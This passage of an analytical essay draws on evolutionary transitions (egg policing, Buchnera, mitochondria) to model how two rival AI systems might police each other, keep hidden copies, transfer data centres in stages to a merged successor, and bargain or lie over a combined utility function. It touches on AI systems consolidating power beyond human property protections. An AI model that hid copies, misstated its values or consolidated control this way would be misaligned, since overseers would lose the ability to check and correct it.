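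Animal bodies have a similar problem, since a cell line that got into the eggs or sperm more often than its neighbours could spread even if it somewhat harmed the body. Frank (2003) describes a disagreement over how animals solved it. The biologist Leo Buss argued that mutations within a body are common enough to cause serious competition, and that animals controlled it by setting aside the germ line, the cells that will become eggs and sperm, early in development. Cells outside the germ line then cannot get into the next generation. Maynard Smith replied that starting each body from a single cell was enough, because its cells then differ only by new mutations, which he thought were too rare to matter.

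In the model's terms, Maynard Smith's answer relies on high relatedness (r), and Buss's relies on policing. Both could be partly right, because a single-cell stage removes inherited differences between cells, so later controls only have to deal with new mutations.

### Egg police and bees that escape them

Honeybee workers do not mate, but they can still lay eggs that develop into males. A worker is related by 1/2 to her own son and by 1/4 to her brother, the queen's son. Her relatedness to a sister's son is 1/8 + 1/(4n), where n is the queen's effective number of mates. With one mate this is 3/8, so a worker gains genetically if her sisters' sons replace the queen's. With two mates it is 1/4, and she has nothing to gain. With ten it is 0.15, and she gains by destroying her sisters' eggs so that the colony raises the queen's sons instead.

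Each worker would still pass on more genes through her own son than through a brother. The colony stays orderly because thousands of other workers, who would rather raise the queen's eggs, may destroy any that she lays.

Data from nearly 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, summarised in lecture slides from the University of Sussex, fit this arithmetic. Workers produce very few of the males in species where they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and a larger proportion where the reverse is true.

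This shows that workers' eggs seldom succeed in such colonies, but not whether workers have stopped laying them. In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) examined that question by comparing ten species with single-queen colonies: nine wasps and the honeybee (*Scientists study insect 'egg police'*, 2006). The more effectively queens or workers killed worker-laid eggs, the smaller the proportion of workers that laid any. Wenseleers and Ratnieks concluded that enforcement largely explains why workers in today's species give up reproduction.

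Ten species is a small sample, and a correlation across species can have other causes. Closer kinship is unlikely to be one of them. *The evolution of competition and policing* notes that in this family of wasps, policing is most intense in the colonies with the lowest relatedness, where kinship should restrain workers least.

Effective policing thus seems to reduce both the number of attempts to cheat and their success. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) use the same reasoning to explain why young females in most species do not try to develop into queens. Frank cautions that destroying eggs moves reproduction from workers to the queen, but this need not make the colony more productive. When he wrote in 2003, nobody had shown that workers redirected the effort they saved into useful work.

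In *Melipona* bees, enforcement comes too late to prevent waste. Honeybee workers decide which larvae become queens, because a queen needs a special cell and special food. *Melipona* queens and workers develop in similar sealed cells, each with its own supply of food, so the workers have much less control over what a larva becomes. Many larvae can therefore compete to become queens. Workers kill most of the surplus queens after they emerge, but by then the colony has already used resources to raise them.

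### Hosts that punish their partners

A host can also enforce cooperation from symbionts unrelated to it by rewarding the useful ones or removing the others. Besides the legumes that feed their better bacteria more, West and colleagues describe squid that use glowing bacteria as camouflage and eliminate bacteria that do not glow. They expect such sanctions to keep cooperation high even when a host's symbionts are unrelated to each other.

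Leaf-cutter ants do something similar with the fungus they grow for food. In an experiment that Frank (2003) recounts, researchers gave groups of ants fungus from their own colony or from another one. The ants always tended their own, but they chewed up and destroyed some of the foreign fungus. This keeps the crop uniform and, over many generations, aligns the interests of ants and fungus more closely.

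That long-term benefit cannot explain how the behaviour evolved. Even if a host's control over its symbionts would eventually make them more cooperative, natural selection favours it only if it helps that host or its relatives soon enough. The ants' weeding meets this condition because incompatible fungi grow poorly together, so removing them improves the harvest straight away.

Host and symbiont also have very unequal control over each other. The ants control which fungus reaches the next colony, and the fungus has no comparable control over the ants, which is why Frank calls this kind of relationship domestication.

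### What suppression leaves behind

None of these controls is perfect. Driving chromosomes survive in many species. Genomes also contain transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, and cells devote considerable resources to keeping them inactive. In plants, some mitochondrial genes stop pollen production. Plants usually pass on mitochondria only through seeds, so losing pollen doesn't reduce how often these genes are passed on, and they are passed on more if the plant makes more seeds instead.

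Cancer persists for a different reason. A cancer cell usually cannot infect another body, so its descendants die with the animal. But cells divide many times within one lifetime, and a line that divides faster can take over before the harm it does to the body stops it. Humans are larger and live longer than mice, so their cells have far more opportunities to turn cancerous, yet Frank reports that the two species get cancer at roughly the same rate. One explanation is that larger and longer-lived animals have evolved stronger controls. A merged AI system meant to last a very long time might likewise need stronger controls than a temporary one, if its parts could change as they ran.

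The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* is a closer parallel to a merger between rivals. It lives in colonies, and neighbouring colonies can join their blood vessels if they share a version of a compatibility gene. Stem cells then pass between them. The joined colonies look like one body, but sometimes the cells of one take over the reproductive organs of the other. The colony that was taken over keeps feeding and growing while producing eggs or sperm with its partner's genes. The compatibility gene limits the damage, since colonies that share a version of it are often relatives.

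The same could happen to A and B. If they combined their data centres and A's software gradually came to make every decision about what to build, A would have absorbed B, even if all of B's machines were still running.

### How much enforcement explains

Biologists disagree about how important enforcement was in the major transitions. West and colleagues argue that active repression played a limited role, because the transitions to complex bodies and insect colonies began in clonal or monogamous groups, where there was little competition to repress. They add that complete repression is hard to evolve, because each further increase tends to bring a smaller benefit, and selection then favors only partial repression. They consider ants, bees and wasps an important exception. Workers in these species are more closely related to their own sons than to their brothers, so even a colony with one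 father has a conflict over who produces the males, and policing was needed to complete the transition.

Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) argue in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* that cooperation at every level of life often relies on enforcement that is difficult to detect. Their examples include the suppression of transposable elements and uniparental inheritance, in which only one parent passes on mitochondria, so different mitochondrial lines do not mix in the offspring.

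Part of the disagreement is over what counts as enforcement. West and colleagues would treat uniparental inheritance as part of how the group forms, because it keeps the mitochondria in each cell closely related. Ågren and colleagues count it as enforcement. The biologists Engelhardt and Taborsky objected that this use of the term is too broad, and they wanted to separate control that works by helping from control that works by harming. Ågren, Davies and Foster rejected both points in *Reply to: Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation* (2020).

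The two sides' evidence also covers different periods. The monogamy evidence is about how insect colonies began, while the egg-laying comparison is about species that have been social for millions of years. Kinship could have started these groups and enforcement kept them together later.

That order of events is a problem for A and B because they could not begin with kinship. The first genomes may be an example of enforcement among unrelated members, as Frank proposed in 1995, but his argument relies on a model of events that left little direct evidence.

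Human societies are better evidence of how enforcement affects unrelated individuals. Frank describes the biologist Richard Alexander's theory that laws spread because they limited competition within a group, which made the group stronger against other groups. Alexander thought, for example, that legally imposed monogamy reduced rivalry among the young men the group depended on in war. Whether or not he was right about monogamy, laws and punishments clearly support large-scale cooperation among strangers, but they have not turned any society into a single individual.

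### Enforcement between AI factions

In Frank's model, A and B would be a group of two with an r of 0.5. Competition would destroy half of the contested resources, and enforcement would be worthwhile if its cost term were below 0.5. These figures are only illustrative, because the model assumes equal strength and measures success in offspring. The reasoning carries over more easily: the more a war destroys, the more resources both sides should be willing to devote to stopping it.

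Three kinds of arrangement might help A and B. They could inspect each other's code to check what the other would do before relying on it. They could jointly monitor how each uses its data centres, much as honeybee workers check the cells of their own colony. Or they could run important machines on hardware that neither controls alone, so that nothing runs on it unless both consent. Shared hardware is the closest to fair meiosis, because it prevents cheating instead of punishing it afterwards. Prevention is better because, as *Melipona* illustrates, punishment comes only after the attempt has harmed the group.

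Enforcement would plausibly be easier for software than for animals or people. An AI system is a file that another party could examine, copy and run under many conditions, whereas governments that sign a treaty cannot inspect the minds of each other's leaders. AI systems could also plan ahead, which natural selection cannot do. A host evolves control over its symbionts only if the control benefits it soon, but A and B could accept a burdensome safeguard now for the sake of peace in ten years. They could also redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, if that made others more willing to deal with them.

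How much this helps depends on whether an inspector can understand what it sees. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and the system's goal isn't written anywhere in the file. Inferring it from those numbers may be more like predicting a person's plans from a brain scan than like reading a contract. Running a copy gives evidence of how the system behaves in a test, but it may behave differently when real power is at stake. Better methods of interpretation could change this, and AI systems might develop them faster than people have. But two sides at war would need methods that work on an opponent that might not want to be understood.

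The AI researcher Richard Ngo has raised an objection that would hold even if inspection worked. People have bodies, which makes it harder for them to hide from a government and easier to punish them for breaking an agreement. Software that can copy itself anywhere in the world may break agreements more easily. Ngo also points out that AI systems could differ in their goals and ways of thinking much more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

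Inspection cannot fully rule out hidden copies, because B can read one copy of A perfectly and still learn nothing about copies it has not found. Controlling hardware helps more, because copies need computers and electricity, and a hidden copy can do little on a large scale without a data centre, which is hard to conceal. Genomes have a comparable problem with transposable elements. Cells have not eliminated these elements, but they keep most of them inactive, and the organism functions. A and B might similarly live with the possibility of hidden copies if those copies could not obtain enough machines to threaten the agreement. The risk would be greater if a small copy could do serious damage with few resources, for instance by sabotaging equipment that both sides depended on.

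Suppression also depends on the number of parties. A driving chromosome faces suppressors from all over the genome, and a worker honeybee that lays an egg faces thousands of other workers. Frank (2003) cites a suggestion that policing works less well in small insect colonies, where one worker may be able to dominate the others. With only two factions, there is no majority to side with the victim. If B accuses A of cheating, B can tolerate it, withdraw cooperation or fight.

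An outside enforcer strong enough to punish cheats may also be strong enough to steal from the people it is supposed to protect. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) studies this problem in a mathematical model of human institutions. In the model, enforcers can keep each other honest through a reputation system, in which they punish any enforcer that fails to do its job. This requires several enforcers, so it would be more useful among many AI factions than between the last two in a war.

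Frank's work suggests that A, as the stronger party with more resources, would do most of the policing. This could suit both sides if the rules bound A as firmly as B. But if A controlled the monitoring and could exempt itself, B would be closer to the fungus in an ant colony, well looked after for as long as it was useful to A. Joint control of hardware would protect B only if A could not override it by force, and a faction with 60 per cent of the data centres and power stations might be able to. If A and B built a successor together, they would not have to police each other indefinitely, but they would still have to make sure that neither side kept enough machines outside the successor to take back control.

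## How members lose the ability to live alone

A mitochondrion cannot leave its cell and live as a bacterium again, so the cell needs no defense against its leaving. In many groups with almost no internal conflict, the members have never become dependent on each other in this way.

### Peace without dependence

Besides social aphids, West and colleagues give three examples of groups that have little conflict but have not made a major transition. The alga *Chlamydomonas* can form groups but can also live as single cells. Hover wasps can breed without helpers, and black bean aphids can live without the *Hamiltonella* bacteria that some of them carry.

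Groups like these last only while conditions favour them. If algal cells clump together to avoid a predator and the predator disappears, the cells can separate, and natural selection will then act on each cell individually. A peace between A and B would be similar if either could leave whenever fighting looked better for it.

Members must depend on each other for their group to count as one individual. A male lion needs lionesses to breed with and zebras to eat, but lions and zebras are not one individual. Similarly, AI systems A and B might both rely on one power grid without relying on each other.

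### From specialisation to lost abilities

Dependence usually grows out of division of labour, which raises output when doubling the effort put into a task more than doubles what it produces. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to divide between photosynthesis and capturing nitrogen, and the output of each task is the square of the effort a cell puts into it. A cell that divides its effort equally produces 0.25 of each product, so two such cells produce 0.5 of each. If each cell takes one task, the pair produces 1 of each. But if output is the square root of effort, two generalists produce about 1.41 of each product and two specialists still produce only 1, so specialising lowers output.

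Some cyanobacteria photosynthesize in some cells and capture nitrogen in others. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which quickly destroys the enzyme that captures nitrogen, so a cell that did both would capture nitrogen poorly.

A member that specialises in one job may still be able to do another if it has to. It becomes dependent only when it loses that ability, as in the higher termites, whose queens cannot raise young and whose workers cannot produce them. West and colleagues report that there is almost no research on why such abilities disappear. They presume, rather than show, that irreversible specialisation brings some gain in efficiency.

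Disuse is probably one reason members lose abilities they once had. While a partner reliably does a job, a mutation that stops an organism from doing it itself does no harm, so selection does not remove the mutation. Corals of the genus *Acropora*, for example, have lost the ability to make the amino acid cysteine and get it from their symbionts instead. Policing can have a similar effect in insect colonies where workers destroy one another's eggs, because a worker there has little use for ovaries. West and colleagues note that policing influences whether workers develop them.

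### *Buchnera* and its aphids

The bacterium *Buchnera*, which makes amino acids that an aphid's diet of plant sap lacks, shows how far such losses can go. *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015) dates the partnership to about 150 million years ago. *Buchnera*'s chromosome is now only about 11 per cent the size of *E. coli*'s, according to *Repeated horizontal acquisition of lagriamide-producing symbionts in Lagriinae beetles*.

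Much of this shrinkage happened early, but it has not stopped. *Genome sequence of the English grain aphid, Sitobion avenae* reports that the last common ancestor of today's *Buchnera* had 616 protein-coding genes. In a comparison of 39 genomes, the strains had between 354 and 587 genes, and only 257 genes were in all of them.

Disuse cannot explain why *Buchnera* has also lost or damaged genes that were still useful. Chance is part of the explanation, because in a small population a slightly harmful mutation can spread by luck, a process biologists call genetic drift. A pea aphid passes about 1,800 *Buchnera* cells to each egg, according to an estimate cited in *Surfing the vegetal pole in a small population*. *Buchnera* also does not exchange genes with other lineages, so it cannot replace a damaged gene with a working copy. Moran (1996), in *Accelerated evolution and Muller's rachet in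 endosymbiotic bacteria*, predicted that bacteria living like this would accumulate mildly harmful mutations.

The host often makes up for the damage, which makes further losses less harmful and lets the symbiont decay further, a spiral that Bennett and Moran describe. In mealybugs and psyllids, two other groups of sap-feeding insects, the bacteria have lost most of the genes for building their outer envelope, and the insects' own genomes now contain genes for building it.

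The insects come to depend on their bacteria too, and for more than the original benefit. Aphids without *Buchnera* produce few or no young even when their food contains enough nutrients. Over millions of years, aphids have accumulated mutations that do no harm while *Buchnera* is present but may be harmful without it. Bennett and Moran add that a host can become dependent in this way even on a harmful microbe, if the microbe is always present.

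Insects depend less on their symbionts than the symbionts depend on them. Some insects have replaced a decaying symbiont or added a second one. The aphid *Cinara cedri* carries a second bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*, which makes several amino acids that its original symbiont, *Buchnera*, no longer can. *Buchnera* has no comparable way to find another host.

Aphids and their bacteria have depended on each other for a very long time, but they still conflict over how fast the bacteria multiply. Aphids seem to contain the bacteria with molecules that resemble the ones insects use against infections. This counts against the idea that dependence alone makes unrelated partners peaceful.

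### The origin of the mitochondrion

The origin of mitochondria is the main example of an egalitarian transition. About two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism from a different branch of life. *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* describes the bacterium as an alphaproteobacterium and the host as a relative of the Asgard archaea. Biologists do not know exactly how the bacterium got inside. Szathmáry leaves open whether the host's lineage had already evolved the ability to engulf other cells.

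Biologists also disagree about what the host gained. *Bacteria–organelle communication in physiology and disease* sets out two explanations. In one, associated with the biologist Lynn Margulis, the bacterium removed oxygen, which was toxic to the host, and used it to produce energy. In the other, the bacterium gave off hydrogen that the host needed. Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, infer that mitochondria in the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes could work both with and without oxygen, which is compatible with either explanation.

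The bacterium probably arrived with several thousand genes. Chen and colleagues' figures for mitochondria show how few remain, even compared with *Buchnera*.

| Genome | Protein-coding genes |
|---|---|
| Typical free-living bacterium | Thousands |
| Last common ancestor of *Buchnera* | 616 |
| *Buchnera* today | 354 to 587 |
| Most gene-rich mitochondria known | 66 |
| Yeast mitochondria | 8 |

Mitochondria are still complex in some respects. A human mitochondrion uses more than 1,000 different proteins. Genes in the cell's nucleus encode about 99 per cent of them, and the cell makes these outside the mitochondrion and then imports them.

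Some genes of the bacterium that became the mitochondrion disappeared, and others moved to the nucleus. Fragments of mitochondrial DNA enter the nucleus all the time, and occasionally one carries a complete gene, leaving the cell with two copies. If the protein made from the nuclear copy can enter the mitochondrion, the mitochondrial copy becomes redundant and mutation can delete it. The mitochondrion then has one more protein that it cannot make itself.

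Kelly (2021), in *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*, argues that moving genes from the mitochondrion to the nucleus saves energy. A human cell has two copies of its nuclear genome but about 5,000 copies of its mitochondrial genome, so moving a gene 1,000 DNA letters long saves the cell from maintaining about 5 million letters. The cell then uses energy to import the gene's protein into the mitochondrion, but Kelly calculates that the saving is usually larger, except for proteins the mitochondrion needs in very large amounts.

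The saving is smaller when a cell has few copies of the mitochondrial genome, so this argument may explain the later transfers better than the first ones. Other possible explanations are that moving a gene to the nucleus protects it from mutation or gives the host more control over the mitochondrion. Kelly objects that genes in mitochondria and chloroplasts often do not mutate faster than those in the nucleus, and that the benefit of control is hard to measure.

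Control over replication helps explain why mitochondria cause their hosts less trouble than insect symbionts do. The most reduced insect symbionts have kept mostly genes for copying themselves and making their own proteins, so a mutation in one of these genes can help a bacterial cell multiply at its host's expense. The genes that control mitochondrial replication are largely in the nucleus, where they spread only if the whole cell does well. Bennett and Moran think this is the main reason mitochondria escaped the progressive decay seen in insect symbionts. An AI system in a position like that of mitochondria would have given up control over when and where to run copies of itself.

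### Cells that lost their mitochondria

Even a dependence as old as the one between cells and their mitochondria can end. West and colleagues mention human parasites that have lost their mitochondria, but *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* notes that two of the best known, *Giardia* and *Trichomonas*, still have reduced mitochondria. The strongest evidence of complete loss comes from oxymonads, single-celled organisms that live in the guts of animals.

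*Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) found no convincing genes associated with mitochondria in the genomes of three oxymonad species. The same methods did find such genes in two free-living relatives, so the methods can detect them. Novák and colleagues date the loss of mitochondria to about 100 million years ago. A similar claim about another species, *Skoliomonas litria*, is less secure, because Chen and colleagues found signs that it may still have a much reduced mitochondrion.

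The oxymonads had first gained another way to build iron–sulfur clusters, small components that many proteins need. Most eukaryotes rely on mitochondria to help build them, but *Iron–sulfur clusters* describes how the oxymonad *Monocercomonoides* uses a system of a kind known from bacteria. This oxymonad can also get energy without oxygen by breaking down sugar.

In this case the host became independent and the mitochondrion disappeared. As with insects that replace their bacteria, the partner with more control over the relationship was the one that could end it. B would have reason to worry about a merger that made it dependent on A but left A free to develop a substitute for B.

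### Why parts become simpler

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, point out that the parts of a larger individual repeatedly become simpler during major transitions. Their examples include mitochondria and the specialised castes of social insects, which have smaller brains. They suggest that intelligent parts may be more useful but simple ones are easier to control, because a part that can invent new behaviour may use it against the whole.

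Control by the host is probably only one reason symbionts become simpler. Disuse, genetic drift and energy savings can also simplify a symbiont, even if its host gains no control as a result. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also treat human culture as an exception, because people have kept their general intelligence and move freely between groups. This fits the view that human societies have not become individuals.

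For AI systems, control could matter more. If A and B both survived inside a merged system, each would have reason to want the other kept to narrow tasks, since a narrow system would be less able to plan a way out. But each would be reluctant to accept such limits first. If the merger instead replaced both with one new agent, that agent could run the factories with simple programs that had no goals of their own.

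### Backups and relearning

Suppose two rival AI systems, A and B, make peace and specialise. A runs all the chip factories and B runs all the power stations. After ten years, A has forgotten how to run a power station. An organism that loses an ability may need millions of years to evolve it again, if it ever does, but A could restore a backup from before the peace. The backup would not lose skills through disuse, and a few extra copies would protect it against damage. A could also relearn the work from manuals or train a new system to do it.

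Specialising in skills would therefore do little to make A depend on B. Specialising in physical equipment would make them depend on each other more, because a power station can't be restored from a backup. But A would need B's power stations only until it had built its own. If A could do that sooner than B could build chip factories, A would have the stronger position, like an insect that can replace its symbiont.

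*Buchnera* and aphids came to depend on each other through a long series of small changes, without needing to agree to it or trust each other. Disuse and drift would not have the same effect on stored software, so A and B would have to create their dependence deliberately. Neither would want to give up its independence first, and each would want proof that the other had given up its own.

Two rival AI systems, A and B, could transfer all their data centres, factories and power stations to M, the merged agent. Any backup copies of themselves they kept would then have almost nothing to run on. Each could check that the other had transferred its large facilities, but not whether it had kept a small reserve.

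If A transferred everything at once, B could keep its own 40 per cent and try to seize the rest before M was ready to defend itself. They could reduce this risk by transferring their shares in ten equal stages, with A giving up 6 percentage points of the total each time and B 4.

| Completed stages | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| 4 | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| 6 | 24 | 16 | 60 |
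| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A side that went first in any stage would risk only a few points. After four stages M would have more resources than either A or B, and after six it would have more than both together, so it could enforce the rest of the agreement. This assumes that resources translate directly into power and that M really has the agreed goals. The staged transfer would fail if one side had a decisive weapon, because that side could not hand it over a tenth at a time.

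**Deleting the originals.** A and B could instead erase themselves and all their backups. This seems more final, but it is much harder to verify because either side could have hidden copies. Whichever side deleted itself first would also leave the other free to break the agreement, unless M could already enforce it.

If A wants only star maps and trusts M to produce the promised share of them, it loses nothing by being deleted. But even if A sincerely wants the merger, it would be tempted to keep a backup in case M turns out to be faulty, so a hidden copy would not prove that A had planned to cheat. Deletion makes most sense after the handover, when a missed copy would have few machines to use.

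**Splitting keys or hardware.** A and B could also put important machines under joint control by splitting the key that unlocks them. Cryptographers can divide a digital key into two shares so that neither reveals anything about the key. For a one-digit key of 7, A could hold 9 and B could hold 8. They would recover the key by adding the shares to get 17 and keeping only the last digit. A learns nothing from its 9, because the key could still be any digit. Real keys are far longer, and the shares can be created without either side ever seeing the whole key.

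Locking machines so that they run only with both sides' shares would be easier to accept than deletion, because the two sides could do it in small batches and neither would have to disappear. They could test whether a machine would run without both shares, but they would find it harder to show that the side holding the machine could not remove the lock or replace the locked part. Splitting the hardware, with A making one essential component and B another, would last longer, but only until one of them learned to make both.

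Shared keys would also give B a veto equal to A's, and A, which started with more resources, might refuse those terms. Either side could threaten to shut everything down to get a better deal. Like *Melipona* bees, A and B would depend on each other and still be in conflict, because sharing keys would not change their goals.

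## How two AI systems could combine their goals in one agent

Under Dai's 2008 proposal, A and B would agree on some mixture of their goals, star maps and forest, and build a single agent, M, to pursue it.

### The jointly built successor

Unlike a merged company, which has to go on supervising its staff, M would need only one check. Building it would take three steps.

1. A and B agree on a compromise goal, including how much influence each original goal will have.
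2. They build M, and each checks that M really will pursue the agreed goal.
3. They transfer everything they own to M.

Most of the risk is in the second step, because either side might plant a hidden preference in M. A and B could reduce this risk by making M easy to check, for example by keeping its goal in a separate component small enough for both to examine in full.

In the third step, Dai included information as well as physical assets. Handing over the machines commits A, but handing over information does not, because A can give M its chip designs and still keep a copy.

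Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, and asked what it would mean for people. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AI systems able to merge would not need laws between themselves, so human property would lose the protection Hanson expected from those laws.

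### Why the compromise is a weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that singles out the formula for M's goal, w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B, from the many ways of mixing two goals. His proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors gave correct proofs.

The theorem assumes that A, B and M each choose the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes Pareto indifference, which means that M is indifferent between two options whenever A and B both are. It follows that M's utility function must be a weighted sum of U_A and U_B, plus a constant. Both weights are positive if M also prefers one option to another whenever one side prefers it and the other is indifferent.

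An example shows why no other formula works. Suppose outcome P is worth 10 to A and nothing to B, outcome Q is worth nothing to A and 10 to B, and outcome R is worth 5 to each. A coin toss between P and Q gives each side an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and R, and M must be too. But M values the toss at the average of its values for P and Q, so it must value R at that average, with no bonus for fairness. The same reasoning applies to every other gamble, and only a weighted sum satisfies all of them.

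*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) also points out that under the theorem the same weights apply in every situation, whatever M is doing. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto condition still leave something close to a weighted sum.

Harsanyi's theorem gives the form of the compromise but doesn't determine the weight w. It also doesn't show that A and B have a reason to build M.

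### Dividing 100 units of resource

Suppose M has 100 units of resource to divide between telescopes and trees, and w is 0.6. Let x be the number of units that go to telescopes.

If each side's utility is linear, so that every extra unit is worth as much as the last, M maximises

0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x.

This rises with x up to x = 100, so M builds only telescopes. B gets no forest, even though its goal has a weight of 0.4.

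Suppose instead that each side's utility is the square root of its resources, so that it takes four times the resources to double the value. M then maximises

0.6√x + 0.4√(100 − x).

At the best division, moving one more unit between the goals in either direction brings no gain. This happens when √x / √(100 − x) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so x is 2.25 times as large as 100 − x. A's goal receives about 69 units and B's about 31.

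| Goal weight of A (w) | Units for A, linear utilities | Units for A, square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 31 |
| 0.5 | Any division is equally good | 50 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 99 |

So a goal's weight can differ from its share of the resources. With square-root utilities, A's weight w would have to be about 0.55 for the merged agent M to divide the resources 60 to 40, the split between A and B before the merger. With linear utilities, a tiny change in w around 0.5 moves all the resources from one goal to the other.

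B's prospects improve if the two sides value different land. Suppose half of the units are desert, where a unit is worth 1 to A and 0.1 to B, and half are rainy land, where the values are reversed. With w at 0.6 and linear utilities, M values a unit of desert at 0.6 for telescopes and 0.04 for trees, so it builds telescopes there. It values a unit of rainy land at 0.06 for telescopes and 0.4 for trees, so it plants trees. Both sides do well, and this kind of gain is the main attraction of merging.

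### Scale, fallbacks and lies

The scale on which A measures its utility is arbitrary. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that a utility function still describes the same preferences if it is multiplied by any positive number or has any constant added to it. But multiplying U_A can greatly change M's behaviour. If A doubles every number in U_A while w stays at 0.6, A gets 90 units instead of 69 in the square-root example, even though its preferences haven't changed.

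Choosing the scale of each utility function and choosing its weight are therefore a single choice. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) notes that absorbing the weights into the utility functions leaves a plain sum. An agreement on w doesn't determine how much each system's goals count until A and B also agree on units.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Gains from trade* that agents who meet should fix a common scale, add their utility functions together and both maximise the sum. But a scale that looks neutral can be very unfair. Suppose A and B are competing for 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 of them and give A a 60 per cent chance of taking the other 80. With linear utilities, war is worth 48 units to A and 32 to B. One natural scale sets each side's prospects in war at 0 and its best possible outcome,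 getting all 100 units, at 1. A has 52 units to gain over war and B has 68, so each unit counts for 1/52 on A's scale but only 1/68 on B's. If the merged agent, M, maximises the sum, it gives everything to A, and B would do better to fight.

The mathematician John Nash suggested choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. This avoids the problem of scale, because doubling U_A doubles every product and so leaves the choice unchanged. Here, if x is A's share, the rule maximises (x − 48)(68 − x), which gives A 58 units and B 42, each 10 more than it would get from war.

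With linear utilities, though, no goal weight makes M prefer the 58 to 42 division to all others. At a weight of 0.5, M is indifferent between all divisions, and at any other weight it gives one side everything. A and B would have to set the weight at 0.5 and instruct M to break ties in favour of 58 to 42. They could also draw lots, with a 58 per cent chance that M pursues only star maps and a 42 per cent chance that it pursues only forest. Each side's expected share would be the same, but one side would absorb the other, with the draw deciding which.

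Both sides also have reason to lie. Suppose A is honest, and B convincingly claims that war would be worth 50 units to it instead of 32. Peace then seems to gain them only 2 units in total, which Nash's rule splits equally, so A gets 49 units and B gets 51. A accepts because 49 is still better than war, and B gets 9 units more than if it had been honest.

In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Armstrong showed that under Nash's rule and two others, a liar who knows everyone's true preferences can force any outcome that the rule could ever select. He extended the result to bargaining rules in general in *lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem*. For each outcome a rule could select, there is some utility function that would produce it, so the liar claims to have that one. Under Nash's rule, the liar can therefore force any outcome that both sides prefer to having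 no deal.

Choosing one side at random to decide everything is an exception, because the winner does what it wants and so neither side gains by lying. But if A won, it would build telescopes on rainy land, and the gain from the two sides' different tastes would disappear. Armstrong thought that only variants of this rule were safe from lying.

He suggested other defences, such as hiding one's own preferences so that a liar cannot tailor a false utility function to them, or making deals with many parties, since a single false utility function is unlikely to exploit them all. The last two powers in a war could not use the second defence. The remaining option is to study the opponent's code and history to find out what it really values. A and B would therefore still need to inspect each other, because Dai's single check on M can establish that M follows the agreement but not whether either side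 lied about its values when making it.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also requires A and B to assign the same probabilities to events. It can fail when they don't, and rivals with different sensors and training may well disagree.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what should replace the fixed weights. He considered two parties, such as two nations, that build a machine to act for both. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Critch showed that such a policy must evaluate each party's goal using that party's own beliefs, and must shift weight over time toward the goal of whichever party's beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

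Critch gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. Critch proved that no robot that puts fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities can carry out this policy.

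To see how the weights move, suppose A and B start with equal goal weights and disagree about whether a new telescope design will work. A gives it a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.5. If the design works, M multiplies each weight by the probability that its owner gave to that result:

A: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
B: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Dividing each by their total, 0.70, gives new weights of about 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B. If the design fails, the weights become about 0.17 for A and 0.83 for B. Each side expects, by its own beliefs, an average weight of about 0.60, so both would accept the bet in advance.

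This differs from what Dai had in mind in 2008. In a note for specialists, Dai described a merged agent that blends the two sets of probabilities into a single set and the two utility functions into a single function. With equal weights, a robot built that way would cut the cake in half, which both Alice and Bob consider worse than the bet.

Critch's rule could also leave one rival with almost no influence over the merged agent. If A and B disagreed in the same way about five unrelated events and all five happened, A's weight would rise from 0.5 to about 0.95, and M would do very little for the forests. B would have agreed to this in advance but would have good reason to regret it, so M would need to be strong enough by then to resist any attempt to undo the merger.

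Critch lists several problems that his result leaves open. A policy that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal, so the rule does not ensure that both parties do better than they would without a deal. A party that exaggerates how well it could do alone may get a larger starting weight. Parties that know different things might prefer to trade information before they bet, and one might give up some of the weight on its goals to learn what the other knows.

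### Objections to the proposal

All of this assumes that A and B have utility functions to combine. Richard Ngo questioned this assumption in the discussion of the 2019 post. He argued that even if an advanced system behaves as though it maximises a utility function, the function may be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can easily write down.

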